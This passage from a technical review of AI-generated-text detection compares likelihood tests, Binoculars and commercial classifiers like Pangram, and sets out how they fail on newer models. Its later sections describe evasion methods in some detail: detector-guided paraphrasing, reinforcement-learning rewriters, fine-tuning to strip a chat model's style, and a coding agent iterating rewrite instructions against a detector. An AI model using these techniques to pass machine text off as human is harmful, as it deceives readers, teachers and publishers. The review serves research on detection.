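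Those results come from using the generator itself as the scoring model, which was impossible with ChatGPT because its interface did not report the probability of a given text. Scoring with a different, public model worked less well. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Fast-DetectGPT* that DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-2's text fell from 0.99 with GPT-2 as the scoring model to 0.85 with GPT-Neo. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.72.

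Their own method drops the rewritten copies. It keeps the text fixed and asks, at each position, how the actual word compares with the other words that a model might have put there:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood if a model redrew every word, each time given the original preceding words. A word with a probability of 1% is weak evidence of a human author if the model spread its predictions over hundreds of words, and stronger evidence if the model gave a different word a probability of 90%. Human texts score near 0 and machine texts near 3.

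The new method gets all the alternatives from one run of the model. It processed a set of news articles in four minutes, compared with 22 hours for DetectGPT. It was also more accurate. With GPT-Neo scoring and another public model, GPT-J, proposing the alternatives, the AUROC on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text rose to 0.93. The method caught about 80% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Binoculars

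Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) named the hidden-prompt difficulty "the capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the request, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are unlikely to appear together. The passage's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, so a simple perplexity test would have classified it as human.

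Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the perplexity of the actual words by the perplexity to expect from a machine at the same positions. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. If p_i(v) is the probability that the instruction-following version gives to word v at position i, and q_i(v) is Falcon-7B's, the score for a text of L tokens is

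B = [−(1/L) Σ_i log p_i(x_i)] / [−(1/L) Σ_i Σ_v q_i(v) log p_i(v)]

Human texts score about 1 on average, and texts below the standard threshold of 0.901 count as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73. Binoculars is similar to Fast-DetectGPT but divides by the expected value instead of subtracting it.

Binoculars, which was built without any ChatGPT text, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text in tests on news, stories and student essays while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English, with or without grammar correction. It misjudged some texts that language models have memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of eleven famous texts fell on the machine side of the threshold. In languages that were scarce in Falcon's training data, such as Urdu, it rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text.

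All of these tests depend on models that anyone can download, since open weights let a researcher compute the probability of any text. GPT-2 was the first such model used for this work and is still in use, although there were stronger ones from other developers by 2023. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) includes perplexity tests that use three sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which measures perplexity after shuffling the text, also worked with GPT-2, but its false positive rate was about six percentage points higher than with GPT-Neo.

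### Transfer to chat models, and the repetition penalty

The table shows the share of unaltered machine text in RAID that each of three tests detected at a 5% false positive rate. None of them was trained on the generators that produced the text.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base model | Mistral, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 66.6% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 53.7% | 49.1% | 75.4% |
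| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% |

Even using the smallest GPT-2 model, GLTR beat OpenAI's large trained detector by 28 percentage points on ChatGPT's text and 20 on GPT-4's, though it did much worse than that detector on GPT-2's own text. Both defenses date from 2019, but GLTR was less closely fitted to GPT-2 and worked better on text from these later models.

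The figures for base models are low partly because half of the open models' samples were generated with a repetition penalty. For every token already used, the penalty divides the raw score by 1.2 before the scores become probabilities. This pushes the generator toward less likely words, which count as evidence of human writing in a likelihood test. Binoculars caught 0.1% of the news articles that Mistral wrote under ordinary sampling with the penalty, and Fast-DetectGPT caught none of the corresponding articles from MPT, another open model. Both detectors caught every GPT-4 article when GPT-4 always chose its most likely word.

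Those are the worst cases that Dugan and colleagues found on news, and the penalty does not always reduce detection so much. Binoculars caught 97.6% of the text from the chat version of Llama 2, even though half of those samples were generated with the penalty. But the penalty is an ordinary setting that people use to make text less monotonous, so someone could defeat these tests unintentionally, which is a separate threat from deliberate rewording.

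### Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models

In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, David (2026) tested Binoculars on text from eight models released between March 2023 and May 2025. The models wrote texts to match human-written scientific abstracts, BBC news and stories from Reddit. The table gives the share of machine text that Binoculars caught at a false positive rate of 1%. David did not test the Anthropic models on news.

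| Generator | Academic | News | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | – | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | – | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | – | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | – | 81% |

David's conclusion that this kind of detection fails on newer models is right for academic writing but too broad for fiction, where Binoculars still detected most of Claude 4 Sonnet's stories.

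The AUROC makes much of the failure look less severe than it was. On GPT-4o's academic text it was 0.88, although the detection rate was zero. The 1% of human texts with the most machine-like scores ranked above practically all of GPT-4o's, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging those human texts detected none of GPT-4o's. On the three newer OpenAI models, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98.

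Trained detectors did better in the same experiment only when their training data was current. A RoBERTa classifier caught at least 95% of a model's text when it was trained on text from that model. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's text caught 97% of GPT-3.5's text but 22% of o4-mini's.

Other tests had similar results. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, by Tufts, Zhao and Li, tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and five other detectors on models and subjects new to the detectors, and found that they performed poorly at a fixed false positive rate. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), tested Binoculars on three recent collections of human and machine text. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.91 on one, 0.68 on another and 0.46 on the third, which is slightly worse than guessing.

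### Why the signal fades, and a test that recovers some of it

David's suggested explanation is that newer models write text that is statistically closer to human writing. This explanation must be incomplete, because his own classifiers recognized the same text almost perfectly, and they would have struggled if it were nearly human in every respect.

Tang and colleagues found that, with Falcon-7B as the scoring model, text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, had a lower likelihood than human text in about 97% of pairs. This reverses the usual pattern, in which machine text has the higher likelihood. Text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B still followed the usual pattern, with an AUROC of 0.78. A test that uses the same direction for every model will therefore fail on one of these two.

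Hans and colleagues had attributed their test's success on unfamiliar generators to the similarity of language models, which had nearly identical components and were trained on data from the same web crawls. By that explanation, Binoculars works as long as a generator's word choices resemble Falcon's. Developers now train their models much more after the web-text stage, which has probably made the models' wording less like what Falcon predicts, though not necessarily more like human wording.

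Tang and colleagues' own test keeps Falcon-7B and uses its probabilities differently. It scores each word twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the previous token. Suppose that "harbor" has a probability of 1% after "the" alone and 40% after "The ship left the". The earlier context has then raised its log-probability by log(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. The test subtracts the average gain that the model's own predictions imply at that position:

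δ = log(p(x)/q(x)) − Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the probability given the full context and q the probability given one token. It adds up δ over the text and divides by the standard deviation to expect. A high total means that the words depend on earlier context more than the model would predict, which turns out to be typical of machine text.

The new score had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three collections. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 80%, 66% and 93% of machine text, while Binoculars caught 24%, 9% and 86%. The probabilities of a scoring model from 2023 therefore still contained a usable signal. On the second collection, where Binoculars did worst, the full-context half of the new score had an AUROC of 0.42 by itself, and the one-token half had an AUROC of 0.93.

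The new test also has weaknesses. It caught only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's text, and deleting characters cut its detection rate on one collection from 66% to 21%. Replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-following version lowered the AUROC on another collection from 0.94 to 0.80. Although the test needs no training, it does need human writing to set its threshold. A threshold that Tang and colleagues set to flag 5% of human texts in one English collection flagged 7% in another and almost 12% in Spanish.

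## Detectors retrained on current models and where they fail

OpenAI's 2019 detector and the likelihood tests both lost accuracy on newer models. Companies that sell detectors try to avoid this by retraining as new models appear. By 2026 their best products caught nearly all text from ordinary prompts and almost never flagged human writing. They did much worse on some text from newly released models, on text rewritten to get past them, and on text from generators that don't write like chat assistants.

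### How Pangram trains its detector

Pangram Labs, a startup in Brooklyn, makes the detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's comparison. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company trains it. The company started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, more than half of them reviews. For each human document in the training set, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", a document on the same topic and of about the same length. For a hotel review, the prompt gives the star rating, hotel name and word count. For a student essay, the model proposes a title for the original and then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which makes the model more likely to write in the same style.

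The matching keeps the classifier from relying on topic or length. Emi and Spero also remove giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a classifier that could rely on them would learn little else.

Adding more random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per type of text. Even with a million examples in total, accuracy stayed below 98%. Emi and Spero think the reason is that most examples are too easy. Training changes a classifier's weights in response to its errors, so a text that it already classifies correctly with near-certainty has almost no effect. They therefore went looking for difficult examples:

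1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human documents and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the rest of the human documents and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these and add both texts to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the new classifier is no better than the last one.

In hard negative mining, engineers retrain a detector on human-written text that an earlier version wrongly flagged as machine-written. Suppose the earlier version flags a bland review of a dentist that a person wrote. The next version trains on that review, labeled as human, and on a machine-written review of the same dentist. Blandness doesn't distinguish the two reviews, so the classifier has to learn other differences between them.

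By the company's own figures, this procedure cut the false positive rate on held-out human documents from 2.29% to 0.02%. Those documents came from the same collections as the training texts, which makes the test fairly easy. For a harder test, Emi and Spero left all email out of the training set and then ran the detector on emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, which is still low but forty times the rate on familiar kinds of text.

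Pangram predicted that its detector would be the only one to keep its accuracy as language models improved. As evidence that the detector generalized, the company reported that it caught over 99.6% of the text from each of seven open models it had not been trained on, at a false positive rate of 1%. In an April 2025 press release, Pangram again said that repeated retraining made the detector "adaptable to new models". These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the releases of early 2026 gave outsiders a chance to check them.

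### Ten weeks to catch up with GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026. For *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg tested Pangram on scientific abstracts written by the new model. Pangram labeled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on abstracts from older models. At the time, Pangram was reporting 99.5% detection of GPT-5.4. Ren and his coauthors could not say why the results differed, but suggested that their texts might have been a different length, or their prompts and subject matter unlike those in Pangram's training data. If so, a vendor can truthfully report near-perfect detection of a new model while its product misses most of the model's text in a particular field.

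When it released version 3.3 on May 13, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that in recent weeks its detector had classified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It claimed a threefold improvement in detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement for Claude Opus 4.7. The improvement that Ren and colleagues measured on GPT-5.4's abstracts came with version 3.3.2, a corrected release from May 18.

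The fix therefore worked, but it came about ten weeks after GPT-5.4's release. During that time, abstracts written by the model could get past the leading detector even when nobody was trying to evade it. Earlier access to GPT-5.4 might have shortened the gap, because Pangram needs a model's output to make its mirrors, the AI-written counterparts of human texts that it trains on.

In July the company replaced version 3.3 with Pangram 4, which is six times larger. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one false alarm in about 24,000 human documents, and says the detector missed 0.34% of machine text. It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916, which must come from a different test set or different scores. If 99.66% of machine texts score above a threshold and 99.996% of human texts score below it, then at least 99.65% of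 pairs of one machine text and one human text are in the right order, so the AUROC must be at least 0.9965. Pangram 4 costs five cents per 100 words, which is two to ten times the previous price according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive outside test so far, which ran Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose language models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. The test is not entirely independent, because one of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram and another helped write the Pangram 4 report. Pangram caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and missed about 3%, several times the company's figure for version 4. It flagged none of 9,687 English documents known to be by people. That suggests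 a true false-positive rate below about 0.03%, which is excellent, but the sample is too small to confirm a rate of 0.0041%.

In *Pangram 3.3*, the company's model card for that version, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) caution that developers can easily train on a benchmark once it is public. To check for this, Desai and colleagues repeated their test on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

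They also found, more surprisingly, that a defender may no longer need a specialized detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given one document at a time and simply asked to judge who wrote it, also caught 97% of machine texts and wrongly flagged one human document. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had judged the authorship of the prose correctly only 55% of the time on a smaller sample, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time on the same sample. A general model can also be cheaper. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. If this continues, defenders will be able to use each new general-purpose model as an up-to-date detector without training it for the purpose.

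### Imitating an author in Epoch AI's test

In July 2026 the research organization Epoch AI published a test of what happens when a user asks a model to depart from its default style. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 authors who had published before 2022. A third were blog posts, a third fiction and a third scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author. For one, the model read five of the author's passages and imitated their style in a new piece on a subject it chose. For the other, it got only a short generic prompt on the same subject, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each kind.

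| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Missed, plain prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The three detectors together made three mistakes in 891 verdicts with the plain prompt, and 115 mistakes with imitation. The worst results were on Gemini's scientific passages, of which Pangram missed 48% and GPTZero 36%, though each figure is based on only 33 passages. OriginalityAI's false alarms were concentrated in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages.

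Some of these misses were verdicts of "Mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero can return when a document seems to be part human and part machine. If Epoch AI had counted those verdicts as catches, Pangram's overall miss rate would have been 6% instead of 10%, and GPTZero's 9% instead of 11%. Zero false alarms in 495 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or a little more, since the five passages from each author are not fully independent.

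The imitation prompt did not mention detectors, so a student who asks a chatbot to match some old essays, and who may only want to sound consistent, would get much the same protection from detection. Scientific writing may be the easiest to disguise because it is already formal and impersonal, so a few samples are enough to replace a chatbot's usual habits. Epoch AI did not test this explanation.

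Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero are probably more alike than Epoch AI's description suggests, which would help explain why they failed on the same kind of writing. Their shared failure therefore doesn't prove that different technologies have the same blind spot. Epoch AI describes Pangram and OriginalityAI as trained classifiers and says that GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", meaning how much perplexity varies within a text. But Emi and Spero attribute that design to GPTZero's original version, and *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) classes the current product as a trained neural network.

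Two detectors with similar error rates on test passages can still disagree about real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that an older version of Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 that it had labeled as human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and nobody knows which was right about any of them. In 108 of these cases, Pangram had labeled the article as AI and GPTZero labeled it as human.

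### Why a fixed detector loses to someone who can test against it

*Hitting a Moving Target* offers a general argument for why detectors like these keep failing. A company releases a classifier and leaves it unchanged until the next version, so anyone who wants to get past it can keep submitting edited versions of a text until one passes. The company sees these texts too, but it can't simply add them to its training set because it doesn't know which ones a machine wrote. It has to work out what the evaders are doing, generate labeled examples and retrain, and then the evaders can start again on the new version. In game theory terms, the company moves first and the evader responds, so if any rewriting gets machine text classified as human, an evader with enough attempts can find it.

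Ren, Raghavan and Garg tested this by having Claude Code, a coding agent, write instructions for rewriting scientific abstracts to evade a detector. The agent applied each set of instructions to machine-written abstracts, checked which rewrites got past the detector, and revised the instructions. It did not need to know how the detector worked. Against Pangram, it found instructions that lowered the detection rate from 96.0% to 27.0%, counting an "AI-assisted" verdict as half a detection. The rewritten abstracts generally kept the original content and were about as long as human ones.

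The experiment covers one kind of document and one generator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also tests an attack designed for one detector, so it is weak evidence of how often Pangram fails in ordinary use. But the attack took little effort, and an agent did most of the work.

Retraining gave limited protection. Ren and colleagues ran three rounds in which they trained their own conventional detector on all the rewritten text from earlier rounds, and the agent then attacked the new version. The agent needed more attempts as the rounds went on, but the detector still caught only 49.2% of the machine text in the last round.

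### Learning from the texts that come in

Their proposed remedy is to let the detector move last. When many people use the same model or the same rewriting tool, the results resemble one another, so a batch of new texts contains information that no single text does. The detector needs only a collection of texts known to be human and a batch of incoming texts without labels. It looks for a rule f that solves

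minimize P_U(f(x) = human) subject to P_H(f(x) = human) = 1

where H is the known human writing and U is the incoming mixture. In words, the rule must accept all the known human texts and as few of the incoming ones as possible.

Suppose 1,000 abstracts arrive, 600 written by people and 400 by a machine. Any rule that accepts all the known human abstracts should also accept the 600, since they are the same kind of writing. The rule can then accept fewer incoming texts only by rejecting some of the other 400. In practice, the program estimates what share of the batch is human, sets aside that share of the most human-looking texts, and trains a classifier to separate the known human texts from the rest of the batch. It then updates its estimate and repeats these steps. The whole process takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

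The adaptive detector detected 93.3% of the adversarial text, compared with Pangram's 27.0%. In the last of the three rounds it detected 99%, about twice the conventional detector's rate.

In that last round, the adaptive detector caught 99% of the machine text, but its accuracy, averaged equally over human and machine text, was 94.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human text. The conventional detector's false positive rate was about the same, so the comparison between those two is fair. Pangram's results, however, imply essentially no false positives, and it judged whole abstracts while the other two judged single sentences. An adaptive detector with a 10% false positive rate could help a journal estimate how much of its mail is machine-written, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anybody.

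The method also needs a batch of texts to learn from, which a company that receives thousands of texts a day has but a teacher with one suspicious essay does not. It also depends on its reference collection of known human texts being representative. If people begin to write differently, their new style will appear in the incoming batch but not in the reference collection, and the program will tend to treat it as machine writing.

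### Human writing changes too

Retraining a detector on new generators doesn't account for changes in how people write. Vendors prefer old human text because they can be sure of its origin, and Emi and Spero used no human text from after 2021. That text becomes less representative of current writing every year, but nobody can be certain that a person wrote a newer web page.

To estimate how much this matters, Ren and colleagues pretended that language models had become widespread after 2010. They trained a conventional detector on human abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later abstracts, all known to be either written by humans or machine-made copies that the researchers had generated. The detector correctly recognized 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 and 73.4% of those from 2020. Its false positive rate therefore nearly doubled, from about 14% to about 27%, although the generator hadn't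 changed.

They did the same with a statistical method from a 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues, which compares word frequencies across a whole collection to estimate what share of it is machine-written. Many studies of AI use in science rely on this method. With training data from 2010, it estimated that 2.3% of the sentences in abstracts from 2010 were machine-written, and 15.1% of those in abstracts from 2020. The true figure for 2020, two years before ChatGPT, was close to zero.

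Most researchers would not accept a ten-year gap, but the effect may already be distorting published estimates. Ren and colleagues trained conventional detectors on 2020 data and applied them to recent abstracts. These detectors estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive method did. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive method's, which suggests that a large and varied training set has been enough to avoid the problem so far.

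For this test, the researchers reversed the adaptive method by giving it known machine text and having it infer what human writing looks like. It then recognized about 90% of human sentences from both 2010 and 2020, but was worse at catching machine text. The alternative is to pay people to write under supervision, but that is expensive, and people may write differently for a detector company than they otherwise would.

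Newer text is also harder to use for checking false alarms. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, compared with 0.01% of the documents known to be human-written. The higher rate could reflect more false alarms, or Carbon could have correctly flagged machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

### Machine writing or the style of chat assistants

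The failures on imitated authors and the drop after GPT-5.4's release raise the question of what these detectors have learned to recognize, which their makers cannot fully answer. Pangram's founder has called its detector a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, and the company has begun examining the classifier's internal layers to find out what it responds to.

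Xu and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, the base model and the assistant built from it. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Xu and colleagues gave both versions the first sentence of a human-written passage to continue, then used two commercial detectors to estimate how likely each continuation was to be human-written.

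| Average probability of being human | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation by the base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Continuation by the assistant version | 30.3% | 17.1% |

Both texts were machine-written, by models with the same architecture and size but different post-training. The results were similar for another model, Qwen3-8B, and when the opening sentence was machine-written. Training the assistant versions further on ordinary web text, without reference to any detector, restored much of the human appearance of their writing. Xu and colleagues concluded that current detectors mostly respond to traces of post-training and to the surrounding text, rather than to anything that all machine writing shares.

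*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) found that Pangram 4, a newer detector, still generally fails to flag text from base models, including larger ones of up to about 30 billion parameters. The paper also noted that Pangram treats such text as outside the detector's scope. That may be a sensible commercial choice, because few people write with base models. These models also learn to match human text, so a detector trained to catch them might wrongly flag more human writing.

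GPT-2 was a base model, so the text that OpenAI asked researchers to prepare for is a kind that a leading detector now leaves out. This suggests that the defenses of 2019 were not steadily improved. Such text could be detected, since OpenAI's detector and OriginalityAI both caught nearly all of GPT-2's output. Ren and colleagues also separated human from machine abstracts almost perfectly, even from single sentences, whenever they had the right kind of training examples, although their generators were assistants. As with the 2019 detectors, the training data seems to determine what gets caught, and vendors now train mostly on the output of chat assistants. It is not yet known whether a detector could reliably catch text from the best base models of 2026.

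Assistants from the same company share a recognizable style. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news and opinion pieces, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the company behind each text. It was right for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including two models released after Opus 5.5. For the other eight companies it was right 20% of the time. In its explanations, it cited GPT's hedging and aphorisms and Gemini's piled-up adjectives. Such explanations may not be the real reasons for its verdicts. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date as evidence that a text was older than language models, but changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose.

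A style that persists from one version to the next would explain why a detector can often recognize text from a model it wasn't trained on. It would also explain why detection can suddenly drop when a company changes how it trains its assistants, though nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5.4.

Fine-tuning can remove the assistant's style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, had chatbots write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples, Pangram flagged 97% of the passages and GPTZero 91%. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Pangram flagged 3% of the resulting passages and GPTZero none. Neither detector flagged any of the human-written passages used for comparison.

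Fine-tuning disguised the text without making the writing worse. Readers with graduate training in creative writing had strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted chatbots, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones, for both quality and faithfulness to the author. The researchers linked the change partly to fine-tuning reducing the clichés that were common in the prompted text. The method cost a median of $81 per author.

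Middlebury's researchers had found the same weakness in 2019, when detectors performed poorly on propaganda from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. It remained after six years of progress in detection. The Texas experiment suggests that a hundred or so labeled samples from a fine-tuned model might be enough to repair a detector for that model. A vendor can buy samples of GPT-5.4's writing on the day it comes out, but may never get any from a model that someone has privately fine-tuned on one author's books.

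## Paraphrasing attacks and the theoretical limit of detection

Rewording machine text with a second program is simpler than fine-tuning a chatbot on an author's books, which takes money and preparation. In 2023, a single pass through a paraphrasing model got most machine text past some detectors. By 2026, a single paraphrase often did little to hide machine text and sometimes made it easier to detect. Rewriting guided by a detector's scores was far more effective, cutting the detection rates of freely available detectors to a few percent on average. Mathematically, detection must fail once machine writing is similar enough to human writing, but measurements on unaltered text suggest that today's chat assistants are far from that point.

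### Why rewording works

Detectors respond to wording, and the same content can be worded in many ways. "The committee postponed the vote" and "The vote will have to wait, the committee decided" report the same event, but a language model assigns them very different probabilities. Paraphrasing can replace some of the likely words that likelihood tests rely on with less likely ones, and it can remove the generator's patterns that trained classifiers have learned to recognize.

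Paraphrasing attacks differ mainly in how much they use a detector. In a plain paraphrase, a model rewords the text once. In a repeated paraphrase, the model rewords its own output several times. Both are done without any information about a detector. In guided rewriting, the attacker uses a detector's scores, either while rewriting a text or while training the rewriting model, and favors output that the detector rates as more human.

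### The attacks of 2023

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, to test plain paraphrase. The researchers trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators express the same content in different words. DIPPER rewords whole paragraphs and can also reorder sentences.

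At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the full GPT-2 model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. It caught 28.7% after DIPPER's lightest rewording and 4.6% after the heaviest. By an automatic measure of meaning, about 94% of the most heavily reworded passages still had roughly the same content. Other detectors caught fewer of the original texts, and most of them also did worse after rewording. OpenAI's 2023 classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%, and GPTZero, then a new product, fell from 13.9% to 1.2%. RankGen, which scores how well a passage continues its opening, rose from 13.5% to 28.5%.

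*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested a much smaller paraphraser, which reworded text from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 one sentence at a time. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598. OpenAI's 2019 detector was less affected. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of AI-generated passages it caught fell from 100% to about 92%. That share fell to 80% when the attacker generated ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one the detector rated most likely to be human-written.

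They also introduced repeated paraphrase, mainly as an attack on watermarks and provider records, which withstand a single paraphrase better than most detectors do. They asked people to rate texts that DIPPER had reworded up to five times. Raters gave 89% of the texts 4 or 5 points out of 5 for grammar and general quality. For preserving the content, 70% of all the texts scored that high, as did 61% of those from the fifth round. A spammer could accept some changes in content, but a scientist who needs every claim in an abstract to stay the same would have to check the result line by line.

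### Paraphrasers leave traces of their own

Two years later, *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, compared all three kinds of attack. It used 2,000 machine texts and 2,000 human texts from MAGE, a collection that covers many generators and subjects. Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did the rewriting, and GPT-4o rated the quality of a sample of the rewritten texts. The table shows the share of machine text that six detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%. MAGE's own detector had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection, and RADAR's developers trained it in competition with a paraphraser.

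| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Three rounds | Guided by OpenAI's 2019 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, large | 16.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI 2019, base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| *Quality rating, out of 5* | – | 4.75 | 4.26 | 4.48 |

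Most of these detectors were weak even on unaltered text. Plain paraphrasing reduced the average detection rate from 29% to 22%, a much smaller effect than DIPPER had on DetectGPT in 2023. Two detectors caught slightly more text after paraphrasing. Two further rounds of rewording brought the average down to 19% and lowered quality by half a point.

A paraphraser is a language model, so it replaces the generator's patterns with its own. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a recent Llama model. The machine texts in their sample had an average perplexity of 14.9, almost the same as the human texts at 15.0, and a plain paraphrase lowered it to 9.3. Many of the generators were older than Llama 3, and rewording made their text more typical of a modern language model. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC therefore rose from 0.67 to 0.87, although its catch rate at the strict threshold hardly changed.

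Other experiments had similar results. In the RAID benchmark, OpenAI's 2019 detector caught more text after T5 had reworded it. *Detecting the Machine* reports that a light rewrite by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, while a heavier second rewrite moved many of them into the detectors' uncertain range. DIPPER, too, has become much less effective. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied it once to texts from RAID, and Binoculars' catch rate fell only from 74% to 68%. The catch rates of all nine detectors they tested fell, most by no more than about 12 percentage points.

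### Rewriting guided by a detector

The last column of the table shows a different kind of attack, in which Cheng and colleagues used a detector's scores to steer Llama 3, as it paraphrased a text, toward wording the detector would classify as human. The average catch rate fell to 3%, and GPT-4o still rated the results higher in quality than text put through three rounds of unguided paraphrase. The rewritten texts had an average perplexity of 14.3, close to the human figure.

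The attack also worked on detectors that were not used in the rewriting. Cheng and colleagues tried guiding the rewriting with each of four detectors, and each time the catch rates of all the others fell. They suggest that good detectors all learn to recognize human writing by roughly the same patterns, so rewriting a text to evade one detector also helps it evade the rest.

The most effective guide was the large version of OpenAI's 2019 detector. It caught only 16% of the unaltered texts, so it was nearly useless for defense, but it still helped an attacker get past newer detectors. OpenAI had expected that publishing the detector would make it easier to evade, but does not seem to have foreseen that it would help people evade other detectors six years later.

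An attacker can also train the rewriting model itself to evade detectors. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to favor those that receive a high reward. Most of the reward was for rewrites that two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and OpenAI's 2019 detector, rated as human, and a little was for preserving the meaning. After training, the model rewrites each text once, without needing a detector.

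Ranganath and Ramesh tested it on 14,656 machine-generated texts from MAGE against four detectors, including Binoculars and MAGE's own detector, which they had kept out of the training. The table gives the average detection rate at a 1% false positive rate and a small OpenAI model's ratings of 500 texts per method.

| Text | Caught, average of four detectors | Quality, out of 5 | Same meaning, out of 5 |
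|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45.0% | – | – |
| Plain paraphrase | 28.4% | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Best of four paraphrases, by a detector's score | 21.7% | 3.77 | 4.02 |
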